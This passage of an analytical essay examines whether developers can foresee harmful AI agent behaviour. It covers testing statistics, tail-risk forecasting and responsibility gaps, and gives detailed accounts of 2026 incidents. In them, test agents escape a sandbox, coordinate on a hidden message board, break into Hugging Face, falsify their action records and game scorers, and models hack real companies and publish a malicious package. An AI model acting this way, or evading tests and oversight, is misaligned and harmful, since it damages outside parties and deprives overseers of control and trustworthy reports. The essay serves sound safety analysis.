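Agents make this harder because they work in a loop, where the result of one action becomes part of the input to the next. The judge may approve every step while the sequence as a whole does damage, as when a series of small, individually reasonable payments empties an account. The loop may also never end. A fixed limit on the number of steps ensures that it does and makes verification possible in principle again, but Melo and colleagues stress that a system that always stops can still be unsafe.

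Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, accepts that someone might verify one fixed system at one moment, but his objection concerns systems that rewrite themselves. Whether a change preserves safety is a question about behaviour, so Rice's theorem applies, and no general procedure can determine whether a safety certificate will survive the next change. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can keep its certificate automatically.

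CSER's point about particular programs also counts against this argument. A developer does not have to allow arbitrary changes, and could require a proof with each change or repeat the checks every time. Gumbau Mezquita reasonably regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality or speed, but developers routinely make similar sacrifices in other engineering. *Liability regimes in the age of AI*, a 2022 analysis of the burden of proof, observes that a system can be unpredictable even after it stops learning, for instance because its training data covered the possible inputs poorly.

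The theorems are therefore a weaker excuse for not verifying a system than they may appear. They rule out a universal checker, which no developer needs, but they don't rule out proving that a particular system cannot exceed a spending limit. Language models are hard to verify mainly because nobody can define "does no harm" precisely enough to prove it, or search all the situations in which a model might do harm, so developers mostly test samples of the model's behaviour.

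### How much a clean test proves

Suppose an agent fails on each run with probability *p*, and that the runs are independent and take place under the same conditions. The chance of one clean run is 1 − *p*, and the chance of *n* clean runs in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians look for the failure rate at which a completely clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

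When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, which gives

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*.

If a test of *n* runs produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, a result known as the rule of three. After 10,000 clean runs, the bound is 3 in 10,000, and an agent that failed at that rate would fail about 300 times in a million runs. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, a paper on early medical trials, gives a formula that also covers other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.6.

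Medical researchers use the rule to interpret trials in which no patient suffered a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that such a result does not prove a treatment harmless. It advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed 141,006 test runs. In 6 of them, or about 1 in 23,500, a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. If every run carried this risk independently, tests of different sizes would give the following results.

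| Number of runs | Expected number of cases | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 | 96% |
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 65% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 1.4% |
| 1,000,000 | 43 | almost zero |

If a problem occurs in about 43 of every million runs, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 65% chance of missing it. The developer would need about 70,000 test runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case beforehand.

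The arithmetic is correct, but both of its assumptions are doubtful here. The runs were not independent, since four of the six came from the same exercise and affected the same organisation. Counting three incidents instead of six runs halves the rate to 1 in 47,000 and raises the chance that a test of 10,000 runs would find no incidents to 81%. Conditions also varied. As the news outlet BTW Media pointed out, the runs differed in model, configuration, date and opportunity, so a precise percentage would be misleading.

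The rate also depends on which runs one examines. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that its first search had missed a set of transcripts with internet access, including one more affected run. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found nothing else as severe. Seven cases in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. Anthropic also built simulations that recreated elements of the incidents, and one of the models involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The simulations used a broader definition of harm, and an automated tester was trying to provoke the model. Even so, the difference suggests that the rate depends on the situation at least as much as on the model.

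Developers can easily overestimate how much evidence a test provides if they count repeated runs of the same task as independent trials. Suppose a test consists of 100 tasks, each run 100 times, and whether the agent fails depends mainly on the task. The 10,000 runs then provide little more evidence than 100 independent trials. If the agent never fails during the test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

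### Forecasting from near misses

Pass-or-fail tests also discard useful information. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 will probably count as a pass, although it is more dangerous than one the model always refuses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses these near misses to estimate what will happen on a much larger scale.

For each prompt, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that the model's answer will show a specified bad behaviour, which they call the prompt's elicitation probability. They then measure how quickly the highest probabilities rise as the number of prompts grows, and extrapolate to larger numbers of prompts. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1 in 100 have an elicitation probability *p* of at least 0.1%, and the top 1 in 1,000 at least 1%. The values of −ln(*p*) at these two thresholds are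 6.9 and 4.6, so moving to prompts that are ten times rarer divides −ln(*p*) by 1.5. If that pattern continues, the top 1 in 10,000 will have a probability of at least about 4.6%, and the top 1 in 100,000 at least about 13%. Jones and colleagues estimate the pattern from the ten prompts with the highest elicitation probabilities in the test, instead of from two points. Extreme value theory, the mathematics of extremes, allows three broad shapes for the tail of a distribution, and they assume the one that produces this pattern.

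In the main experiments, researchers generated prompts that tried to extract instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances from Claude models. Most of the forecasts concerned the probability of one specific harmful answer, which takes little computing power to calculate. When the researchers used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all combinations of test size and deployment size, 72% were. The method underestimated the risk, which is the more dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts.

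The researchers also tested whether instructions that give a model a particular job, such as health assistant, would lead it to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Forecasts based on a small test were off by an average of 5 percentage points. The average error rose to 14 points in the cases where developers most need a forecast, when none of the instructions in the small test had made the bad answer the more likely one.

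Very small probabilities matter when a model answers many prompts. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63%, even though no single prompt looks alarming. Estimating such small probabilities by brute force takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a more efficient method called importance sampling. Researchers steer a model towards harmful answers so that these appear often, then correct for the steering by weighting each answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it.

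The forecasts of Jones and colleagues still depend on later prompts resembling the test prompts. Their experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the model, or users who find new purposes for it. The largest deployments they simulated were about a thousand times the size of the test, whereas a popular model may answer billions of prompts a day. The researchers must also specify the behaviour they are looking for, so a developer can use the method to learn that a known danger is more common than it looked, but not to discover a danger that nobody has named. A developer who had the method and did not use it would find it harder to argue that a known danger was unforeseeable.

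### Do abilities appear suddenly?

Forecasting becomes even harder when the model changes. Jason Wei and colleagues argued in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that some abilities are absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. This is a narrower use of "emergent" than Calo's. In one example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but the score rose sharply in the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). If dangerous abilities appear the same way, tests on a small model give little warning about a large one.

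Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten characters, and the model gets each one right with probability *q*. A test that accepts only perfect answers gives an average score of *q*¹⁰. As *q* rises from 50% to 80% to 95%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%, so steady improvement looks like a sudden leap. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, they found that more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

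That explanation is convincing but incomplete, because in many real tasks only a fully correct answer counts. If an agent making a payment gets nine of the ten digits of an account number right, the money still goes to the wrong place. A smooth measure also helps with prediction only if someone chooses it beforehand and knows how scores on it relate to success at the task.

Research in 2025 gave some support to both sides. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho found that performance on particular tasks followed a predictable trend in only 39% of the cases they examined. Rosie Zhao and colleagues found that models of the same size, trained in the same way from different random starting points, could fall into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. The chance that a model has the ability may therefore change smoothly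 with size, but this does little to help a developer who trains only one model predict whether it will have the ability. Developers still treat the problem as unsolved. In July 2026 Anthropic said the reason for testing models before release was that "we don't yet know" what they are capable of.

Calling an ability "emergent" does not tell us whether its developer could have seen it coming. If partial scores were rising steadily and nobody plotted them, the surprise came from not looking. The surprise is closer to a real limit of foresight if reasonable measures gave no sign of the ability.

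### When a model recognises the test

Every method based on testing relies on the model behaving in tests much as it does in ordinary use. This condition fails if the model can recognise tests and behaves differently in them. Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about 1,000 of 10,000 clean runs are then evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use, and the rule of three's upper bound on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If the model recognises every test, no number of clean runs provides a bound.

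An agent can behave differently under test without planning to deceive anyone. Even Ofria's digital organisms evolved to behave differently in his test environment, and training a language model against tests it can recognise could have a similar effect. A related concern is that the honesty of a late version of o3 depended on what it had read about the grader.

Anthropic found a hint of this when it questioned Claude Mythos 5 about its actions. The model was more willing to admit that they might have caused harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. In other cases, recognition seems to make behaviour worse. In every simulated run of the incidents that included a severely harmful action, the model treated some part of the situation as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as fake in 76% of its severely harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted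 that the infrastructure was real but dismissed the people as bots or actors.

The models were right that those environments were simulations, so the results may overstate what they would do in the real world. But during the original incident, Mythos 5 had also described the real internet as a simulation. Anthropic suggests that a model trained largely in simulated environments may lean towards that conclusion whenever it is uncertain. The error from models recognising tests can therefore go in either direction, and its size is unknown, so a developer cannot correct for it by assuming that real behaviour is better or worse than test behaviour.

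More realistic tests would help, but they are difficult to build. In Anthropic's simulations, another language model writes the messages that are supposed to come from humans, and their style can reveal that the situation is a test. Anthropic admits that, before the incidents, it had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. It has since added such tests and expects that other gaps remain.

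A bound does not depend on what a model believes about its surroundings. A sandbox with no route to the internet confines a model that suspects it is being tested just as well as one that doesn't. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* makes such sandboxes the default for cybersecurity tests and calls for checking the configuration before each test. In the incidents, the developer and its testing partner wrongly believed that the connection was closed. They could have found the open connection by checking, though they might never have predicted what the models would do with it.

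## What have real incidents with AI agents shown?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to attack it. This is probably the best-documented case of agents doing serious harm that their developer did not intend. OpenAI published a dated account, and outside investigators read the agents' messages and reasoning, so we can compare what the agents did with what OpenAI's staff already knew.

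### The test and its sandbox

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must use one specified security flaw to break into a program and retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag. The instructions prohibited any other method. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block dangerous cybersecurity requests in its products, to measure the most the models could do.

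The agents had no direct internet access, and each was meant to work alone. But agents often need standard software packages, so OpenAI let them fetch these from Artifactory, a package store it ran on its own systems. Many agents used the same login details for it. Artifactory could also fetch material from the internet, so a flaw in it could let the agents reach the internet too.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimated in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that METR had found cheating at an unusually high rate before its release.

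### Two months of warnings

The trouble began during training on 8 May, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using online files it could not reach. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. After searching at length for a solution, the agent tried to reach the internet through Artifactory. It failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file, reasoned that other agents might have it, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, creating a message board that nobody had designed. They could do this without hacking anything, using the login details OpenAI had given them.

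The table compares what the agents did next with what staff knew, using the dates in OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly with information from the board | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and cases of forbidden internet access |
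| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over Artifactory during an ExploitGym run | An alert led responders to the run and the message board; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it stopped working | Responders found the administrator-level break-in on 5 July, took Artifactory offline, blocked the known flaw and brought up a rebuilt version |
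| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again by another route and started a new board | OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 9–13 July | Found exposed Hugging Face login details online and broke into the company's systems | OpenAI lists no alert for these days |
| 16–17 July | Had lost their access to Hugging Face on 13 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in; OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask about its own data |
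| 19–21 July | Gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's own cloud systems | An alert on 19 July led staff to the ExploitGym runs; they traced the link to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed the incident on 21 July |

On 10 July an agent found 14 working sets of Hugging Face login details in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to reveal confidential information, and by the afternoon agents were running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours they went from access to one machine to administrator-level control over several groups of machines. They ran code on 41 of the production machines that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

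OpenAI's strongest excuse is that the agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory. That reasonably explains why the sandbox failed the first time, but it is a much weaker excuse for what happened in July, because by then OpenAI knew that agents would attack Artifactory and could succeed.

The decision on 27 June is hard to defend even without hindsight. Responders had found that agents were using Artifactory both to talk to each other and to move around the network, which was supposed to be impossible. Agent activity in the store continued for another week, until it caused the failure on 4 July. OpenAI says that when it made its repairs on 5 and 6 July, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But responders had identified the board eight days before the repairs began. The company had the information it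 needed, but the people who decided whether to restart the tests had not received it.

The repairs also addressed the specific flaw more than the behaviour. Agents reached the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the start of the earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined. The rebuild had erased the old messages, yet agents had a new board by that afternoon. One likely reason is that OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when the first board and the route to the internet existed, and deleting the messages could not undo anything the model had learned from using them.

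OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face while investigating a 19 July alert about the agents' separate intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. Staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored with another company, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in to its systems. OpenAI now accepts that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

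### Inside the message board

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices, where they received the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and written reasoning.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the main board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began.

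The agents divided up the work. One agent with an unusually large computing budget sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Agents claimed jobs, asked others to hold off, and vetoed proposals. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began to sign messages cryptographically. But one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a high-stakes plan, and went ahead when none replied.

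Some agents with little computing budget left also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, because the results might help the rest of the group cheat. One agent hesitated over losing its remaining budget, then concluded, "Rational expected aggregate: sacrifice". These agents expected to earn nothing, unlike the CoastRunners boat, which earned points by circling, so their behaviour does not fit the usual picture of reward hacking.

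OpenAI has a plausible explanation. It trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and this training rewards helping other agents. OpenAI thinks the models kept this habit when no such tool was available. If so, they made the same kind of error as the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin. An agent that learned to help other agents would keep doing so even when that meant attacking a stranger's servers.

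The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that it was outside the intended scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Wijk and colleagues found that ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did. They found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that tried. One agent did recognise malicious activity and refuse to take part. When a second agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, a third vetoed the email as social engineering, and the second complied.

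At least 20% of the agents in the transcripts also showed a clear interest in falsifying the record of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in some places, though only in small and obvious tests. Their stated aim was nearly always to fool the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts, unless those logs are separate from the record OpenAI gave the investigators.

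### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore could not assess the warnings in May, how training had produced the behaviour, or OpenAI's response. They could not question the research model, because OpenAI had shut it down, and they had to ask OpenAI for data instead of retrieving it themselves. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

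Another weakness is that the three investigators relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, because there were more than a thousand and many were millions of words or word fragments long. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. They made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one chart, and tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. The investigators could not rule out that the model misled them on purpose.

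This affects the investigators' conclusions about why agents acted more than it affects the message count, because those conclusions depend much more on GPT-5.6 Sol's judgement. The count comes from stored files, and the investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages to check that their transcripts covered most of the activity.

### Stealing answers or studying the scorer

The accounts differ on what the agents wanted from Hugging Face. According to OpenAI, the agents suspected that Hugging Face hosted answers to their tasks and went to get them. Wijk and colleagues concluded that most of the agents were trying to find out how the scorer worked.

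By then the agents hardly needed answers, because within hours of setting up the main board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without doing the task. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that a second check would examine how each agent had obtained its flag. They set out to learn how to get past this check, and hoped that data stored at Hugging Face would help.

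Hundreds of agents broke into a company largely to learn about a check that OpenAI did not use. Any agent could have submitted the flag it had worked out and received full marks.

The evidence on motive is weaker than this story suggests. An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 expressed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. The main motive was understanding or reaching the scorer for about 60 agents, and finding solutions or records for about 30. GPT-5.6 Sol classified the agents, and the investigators did not have time to check its work carefully. They also considered the two motives hard to tell apart. An agent reading another agent's attempt might be looking for an answer, for clues about scoring, or for both.

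Both accounts describe reward hacking, so the disagreement makes little difference to whether OpenAI should have expected cheating, but it matters more for prevention. If the agents were looking only for answers, keeping the answers somewhere safe would have removed the reason for the attack. Agents looking for information about a scorer might search anywhere, including places that have none.

### Impossible tasks and trained habits

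OpenAI blames the attack on "a rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents that drew models away from their goal.

The evidence for the role of impossible tasks is strong. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

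OpenAI had grounds to expect this. ExploitGym's creators had estimated that about 30–40% of the targets might be impossible to break into through the specified flaw, and their May 2026 paper had also reported agents taking unintended routes. If that estimate is right, about 270 to 360 tasks could not be solved through the specified flaw, yet only 198 had never been answered correctly. Agents may therefore have got some of the flags in another way.

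Agents were more likely to join the board when their tasks were harder and when they spent longer reasoning. OpenAI had given some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its public products allow, to find the limits of their abilities.

Training had also rewarded the same kind of behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to give a post on a test website a particular time stamp, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent explored its surroundings, took control of the machine and changed the time directly. In another, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original, but it found a way to access the original and copied it.

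After the incident, OpenAI searched past training runs for more examples and found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the attack. In one of those runs, agents also probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as passing on data that other agents should not have had, rose sharply. OpenAI already had most of the evidence for these findings before July, in reasoning its models had written down. But the search was much easier after the incident, because OpenAI then knew what to look for.

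The three causes led to one another, so OpenAI's word "rare" fits less well than it would if they were independent. An impossible task gives a persistent agent a reason to keep searching, a long search is likely to turn up the message board, and the board supplies tools and company for further searching. If the causes were independent and each had a one in ten chance of occurring, all three would coincide only once in a thousand times. With thousands of agents running at once, at least one was likely to find the board.

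By 7 July, little of the general pattern was new to OpenAI as a company. Its staff had seen forbidden internet access, the message board and an administrator-level break-in, but they had not seen agents attack another company on this scale. OpenAI calls the attack the first known case of a group of AI agents acting offensively without authorisation. OpenAI could have kept the tests switched off until it understood what had happened, even though nobody could reasonably have predicted that agents would volunteer to fail for one another, or attack Hugging Face because of an imaginary check.

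### Anthropic's models and an open connection

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review its own cybersecurity tests, where it found its first three incidents, each involving a different model. The models had internet access because of a misconfiguration in tests built by Anthropic's partner, Irregular, and had not broken out of a sandbox. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation without internet access, and the prompts did not limit where they could look for the flag. OpenAI's agents could see that their instructions excluded Hugging Face, whereas Anthropic's models had been told to attack and given false information about their surroundings.

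The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real.

Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. When it had trouble reaching the fictional target, it found the real company online and broke in, gaining access to a database with several hundred rows of production data. This happened in four runs. In each, the model eventually recognised that the system was real but did not stop for that reason. In two runs, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

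Claude Mythos 5 found instructions telling a fictional company's staff to install a software package that did not exist. It created a malicious package with that name and published it on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Its efforts to open an account there included trying to find money to pay for a phone number. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's login details to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026.

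An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It had treated everything it found as part of the exercise, but later noticed that the system belonged to an account unconnected to the challenge. It concluded that the target was real and stopped.

In July, Anthropic regarded these events as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. It also noted, cautiously, that only the newest model had stopped on its own, which was consistent with more advanced models behaving better. By September, it had changed its mind about the type of failure and weakened the evidence that more advanced models behave better. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, which favours whatever conclusion lets the model continue, and to recklessness in pursuing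 a task.

Researchers restarted the models from particular points in the transcripts, sometimes after editing the evidence the models could see. When the researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation, it acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed individual pieces of evidence from the incident to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system than the original had been during its task.

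Opus 4.7 responded better to clues that nobody had authorised the attack, and went ahead with it much less often when researchers added them. The research model's restraint in the original run was partly luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. A developer with only the original transcript could easily have concluded that this model was safe.

Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed based on what they wrote. The same caution applies to the reasoning of OpenAI's agents, including their statements about altruism. A model's written reasoning is useful evidence of why it acted, but it can leave things out or justify a choice the model would have made anyway.

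Anthropic later found another affected run, which brings its count to four incidents and seven runs. In that run, in January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task. Anthropic has not yet studied this case as closely as the others. The count does not include an incident that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. According to Anthropic, the testers in that case had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online. A connection left open by mistake therefore cannot explain every case.

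The initial failure at Anthropic was ordinary. A simple check would have revealed both the open connection and the fact that the fictional company shared its name with a real one. The models' next actions were harder to foresee in detail, but Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour, including an earlier model that searched a computer's running programs for login details. However, Anthropic's tests before release had given no warning of behaviour this severe.

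### An agent in ordinary use

Agents can also do damage without escaping from anything. In April 2026, an AI agent in commercial use deleted a database belonging to the company PocketOS. An agent can delete a database only if it can obtain permission to, whether or not anyone meant it to have that permission. The agent's reasons may be impossible to anticipate, but the people who set up its access can check beforehand what it can delete and whether a copy exists out of its reach.

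## Is anyone morally responsible for what no one foresaw?

A person is morally responsible for a harm if others can fairly blame them for it, or at least demand an explanation, whatever a court would decide. It is fairly easy to see whom to blame when a simple check would have prevented the harm, as with the open internet connection in Anthropic's tests. It is harder when everyone took care and a machine that had learned its own behaviour still injured someone. Some philosophers think nobody is morally responsible in such a case, and call this a responsibility gap.

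### Matthias's argument

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias imagines an advanced version of AIBO, Sony's robot pet, that can change the way it walks. The robot finds that galloping makes its battery last longer, and while running around a flat it hits and injures a small child. As in Calo's garage example, the software saves energy in a way that hurts someone.

Matthias thinks responsibility for ordinary machines depends on the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do and so gives users control over it. Even a candle has an unwritten manual, because everyone knows how candles behave. Someone who burns down a house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. But no manual can describe a robot that keeps changing its own behaviour.

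1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. When a machine goes on learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control its behaviour well enough to meet that condition.
3. Nobody else has more control over the machine than they do.
4. So nobody is responsible for the harm that results from what the machine has learned.

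The second premise looks doubtful even on Matthias's own account of learning. A system that learns by trial and error is bound to make errors, he writes, and its designer "must explicitly permit them". A designer who permits errors knows that some will occur. Matthias answers that statistical knowledge is not enough, since knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not guarantee that a particular lift won't make a mistake. That is true, but a maker can decide whether a risk is small enough without such a guarantee. Control also does not always require prediction. A limit on the robot pet's speed would have made a collision less dangerous even if nobody had thought of galloping.

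In a footnote, Matthias accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without properly advertising their dangers. He calls this "a different point", but several later replies depend on it.

### A weapon that chooses its targets

In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) asks who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombed enemy soldiers who had laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft attacks for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a targeting error. A human who did the same would be charged with a war crime.

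Sparrow argues that the programmers, the commanding officer and the machine all cannot fairly be held responsible. The programmers may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, and a machine that learns from experience can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer did not control the machine's choice. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. Sparrow believes that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

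Sparrow's argument depends less on unpredictability than Matthias's does. Sparrow accepts that if a weapon were merely unpredictable, using it would be like firing long-range artillery, where the officer who gives the order is responsible for shells that miss their target. He argues that a responsibility gap arises only if the machine really chooses its targets but is not a moral agent.

Neither of Sparrow's main comparisons quite supports his argument. Parents stop being responsible for what their children do because the children become adults who are responsible for themselves, and Sparrow thinks machines will not do this for the foreseeable future. He also compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not control but are too young to be responsible for them. But if a commander armed ten-year-olds, most people would blame him more, not less, because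 he couldn't control where they shot.

### Control over a risk

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, grants that responsibility requires control and argues that the commander has it. By his definition, a person controls an outcome if, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen when they gave a certain order and would not happen otherwise. A commander who sends an autonomous drone on patrol does not control whether it bombs particular soldiers, because on a similar patrol it might have bombed others or nobody. But the commander does control whether anyone in the area risks being bombed.

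To show that this is enough, Himmelreich imagines a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies but is plainly responsible. The drone's commander means no such harm, so Himmelreich adds a case with good intentions. The head of a mountain rescue team orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber, and both the climber and a ranger die. If the order was right, the team's head deserves no blame but still has to explain the decision and perhaps apologise.

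This is a good argument that someone must answer for what the drone does. It is less useful for deciding who deserves blame, because control over a risk is so easy to have. Anyone who sells ladders controls whether their customers risk falling off one. Blame then depends mostly on what the person should have known. Himmelreich thinks commanders will usually meet this condition too, since everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong target. That is reasonable for a machine built to drop bombs. The same reasoning would be harsh on a developer who ran into emergent misalignment before anyone had reported it, because knowing that models can misbehave gave no warning of that effect.

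### Tracing the harm to an earlier choice

Another reply is to trace responsibility back to an earlier moment, when someone still had both knowledge and control. Suppose the maker of the robot pet knows that it will change its walk in customers' homes, and that nobody can predict how. The gallop surprises the whole company, but the company knew that it was putting an unpredictable moving machine into rooms with small children, and it could have kept the robot off the market. It is responsible for choosing to sell the robot, even if not for the gallop. Some philosophers also hold the company responsible for the injury, because it resulted from that choice.

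Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, reason similarly about a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They are less sure about the technology's developers, who often have less say in such decisions. The same reasoning applies to OpenAI, which resumed its cybersecurity tests in July after its agents had broken out of their sandbox.

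Tracing responsibility back leads to a decision, but that decision may have been a good one. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (Danaher, 2022) discusses hospital managers who let a machine divide the budget between treatments. The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci holds that the managers are as responsible as if they had divided the money themselves. Danaher disagrees, arguing that the decision to delegate can be fully justified and blameless even when the machine's allocation turns out badly.

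Tracing also leaves the role of luck unclear. Suppose two companies sell the same robot with the same precautions, and only one company's robot hurts a child. If people are responsible only for the risks they take, the companies are equally to blame. Those who believe in moral luck, the idea that chance can affect how much blame a person deserves, would put more blame on the company whose robot hurt the child.

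### Where a gap could remain

Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks when a responsibility gap could arise. He imagines an engineer who deploys a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to identify or reduce its risks, and the vehicle injures bystanders. The engineer could not predict what the vehicle would do, but is obviously to blame. Königs concludes that no gap exists where people were negligent, reckless or malicious. He then challenges those who believe in gaps to describe conduct that is blameless when an autonomous system causes the harm but would be blameworthy if a conventional machine caused it.

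A maker who tests a controller thoroughly but cannot inspect it may not be to blame for a fault that testing missed. A maker who tests an ordinary lift but never reads its control program may be careless, because reading the program could reveal a fault. A neural network contains no readable list of rules, so testing may be nearly all that its maker can do. If so, responsibility gaps are possible but much rarer than Matthias suggests, and the maker still has to justify choosing a controller that nobody can read.

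Königs also doubts that a responsibility gap would be bad. He argues that if gaps arise only when everyone has been careful, they don't remove the incentive to be careful, as people worry they would, because careless people gain nothing from them. He is unpersuaded by Sparrow's claim that killing people when no one is responsible treats them like vermin. A government can honour the dead in other ways, he argues, and the best way to respect civilians is to avoid killing them, which might even require autonomous weapons.

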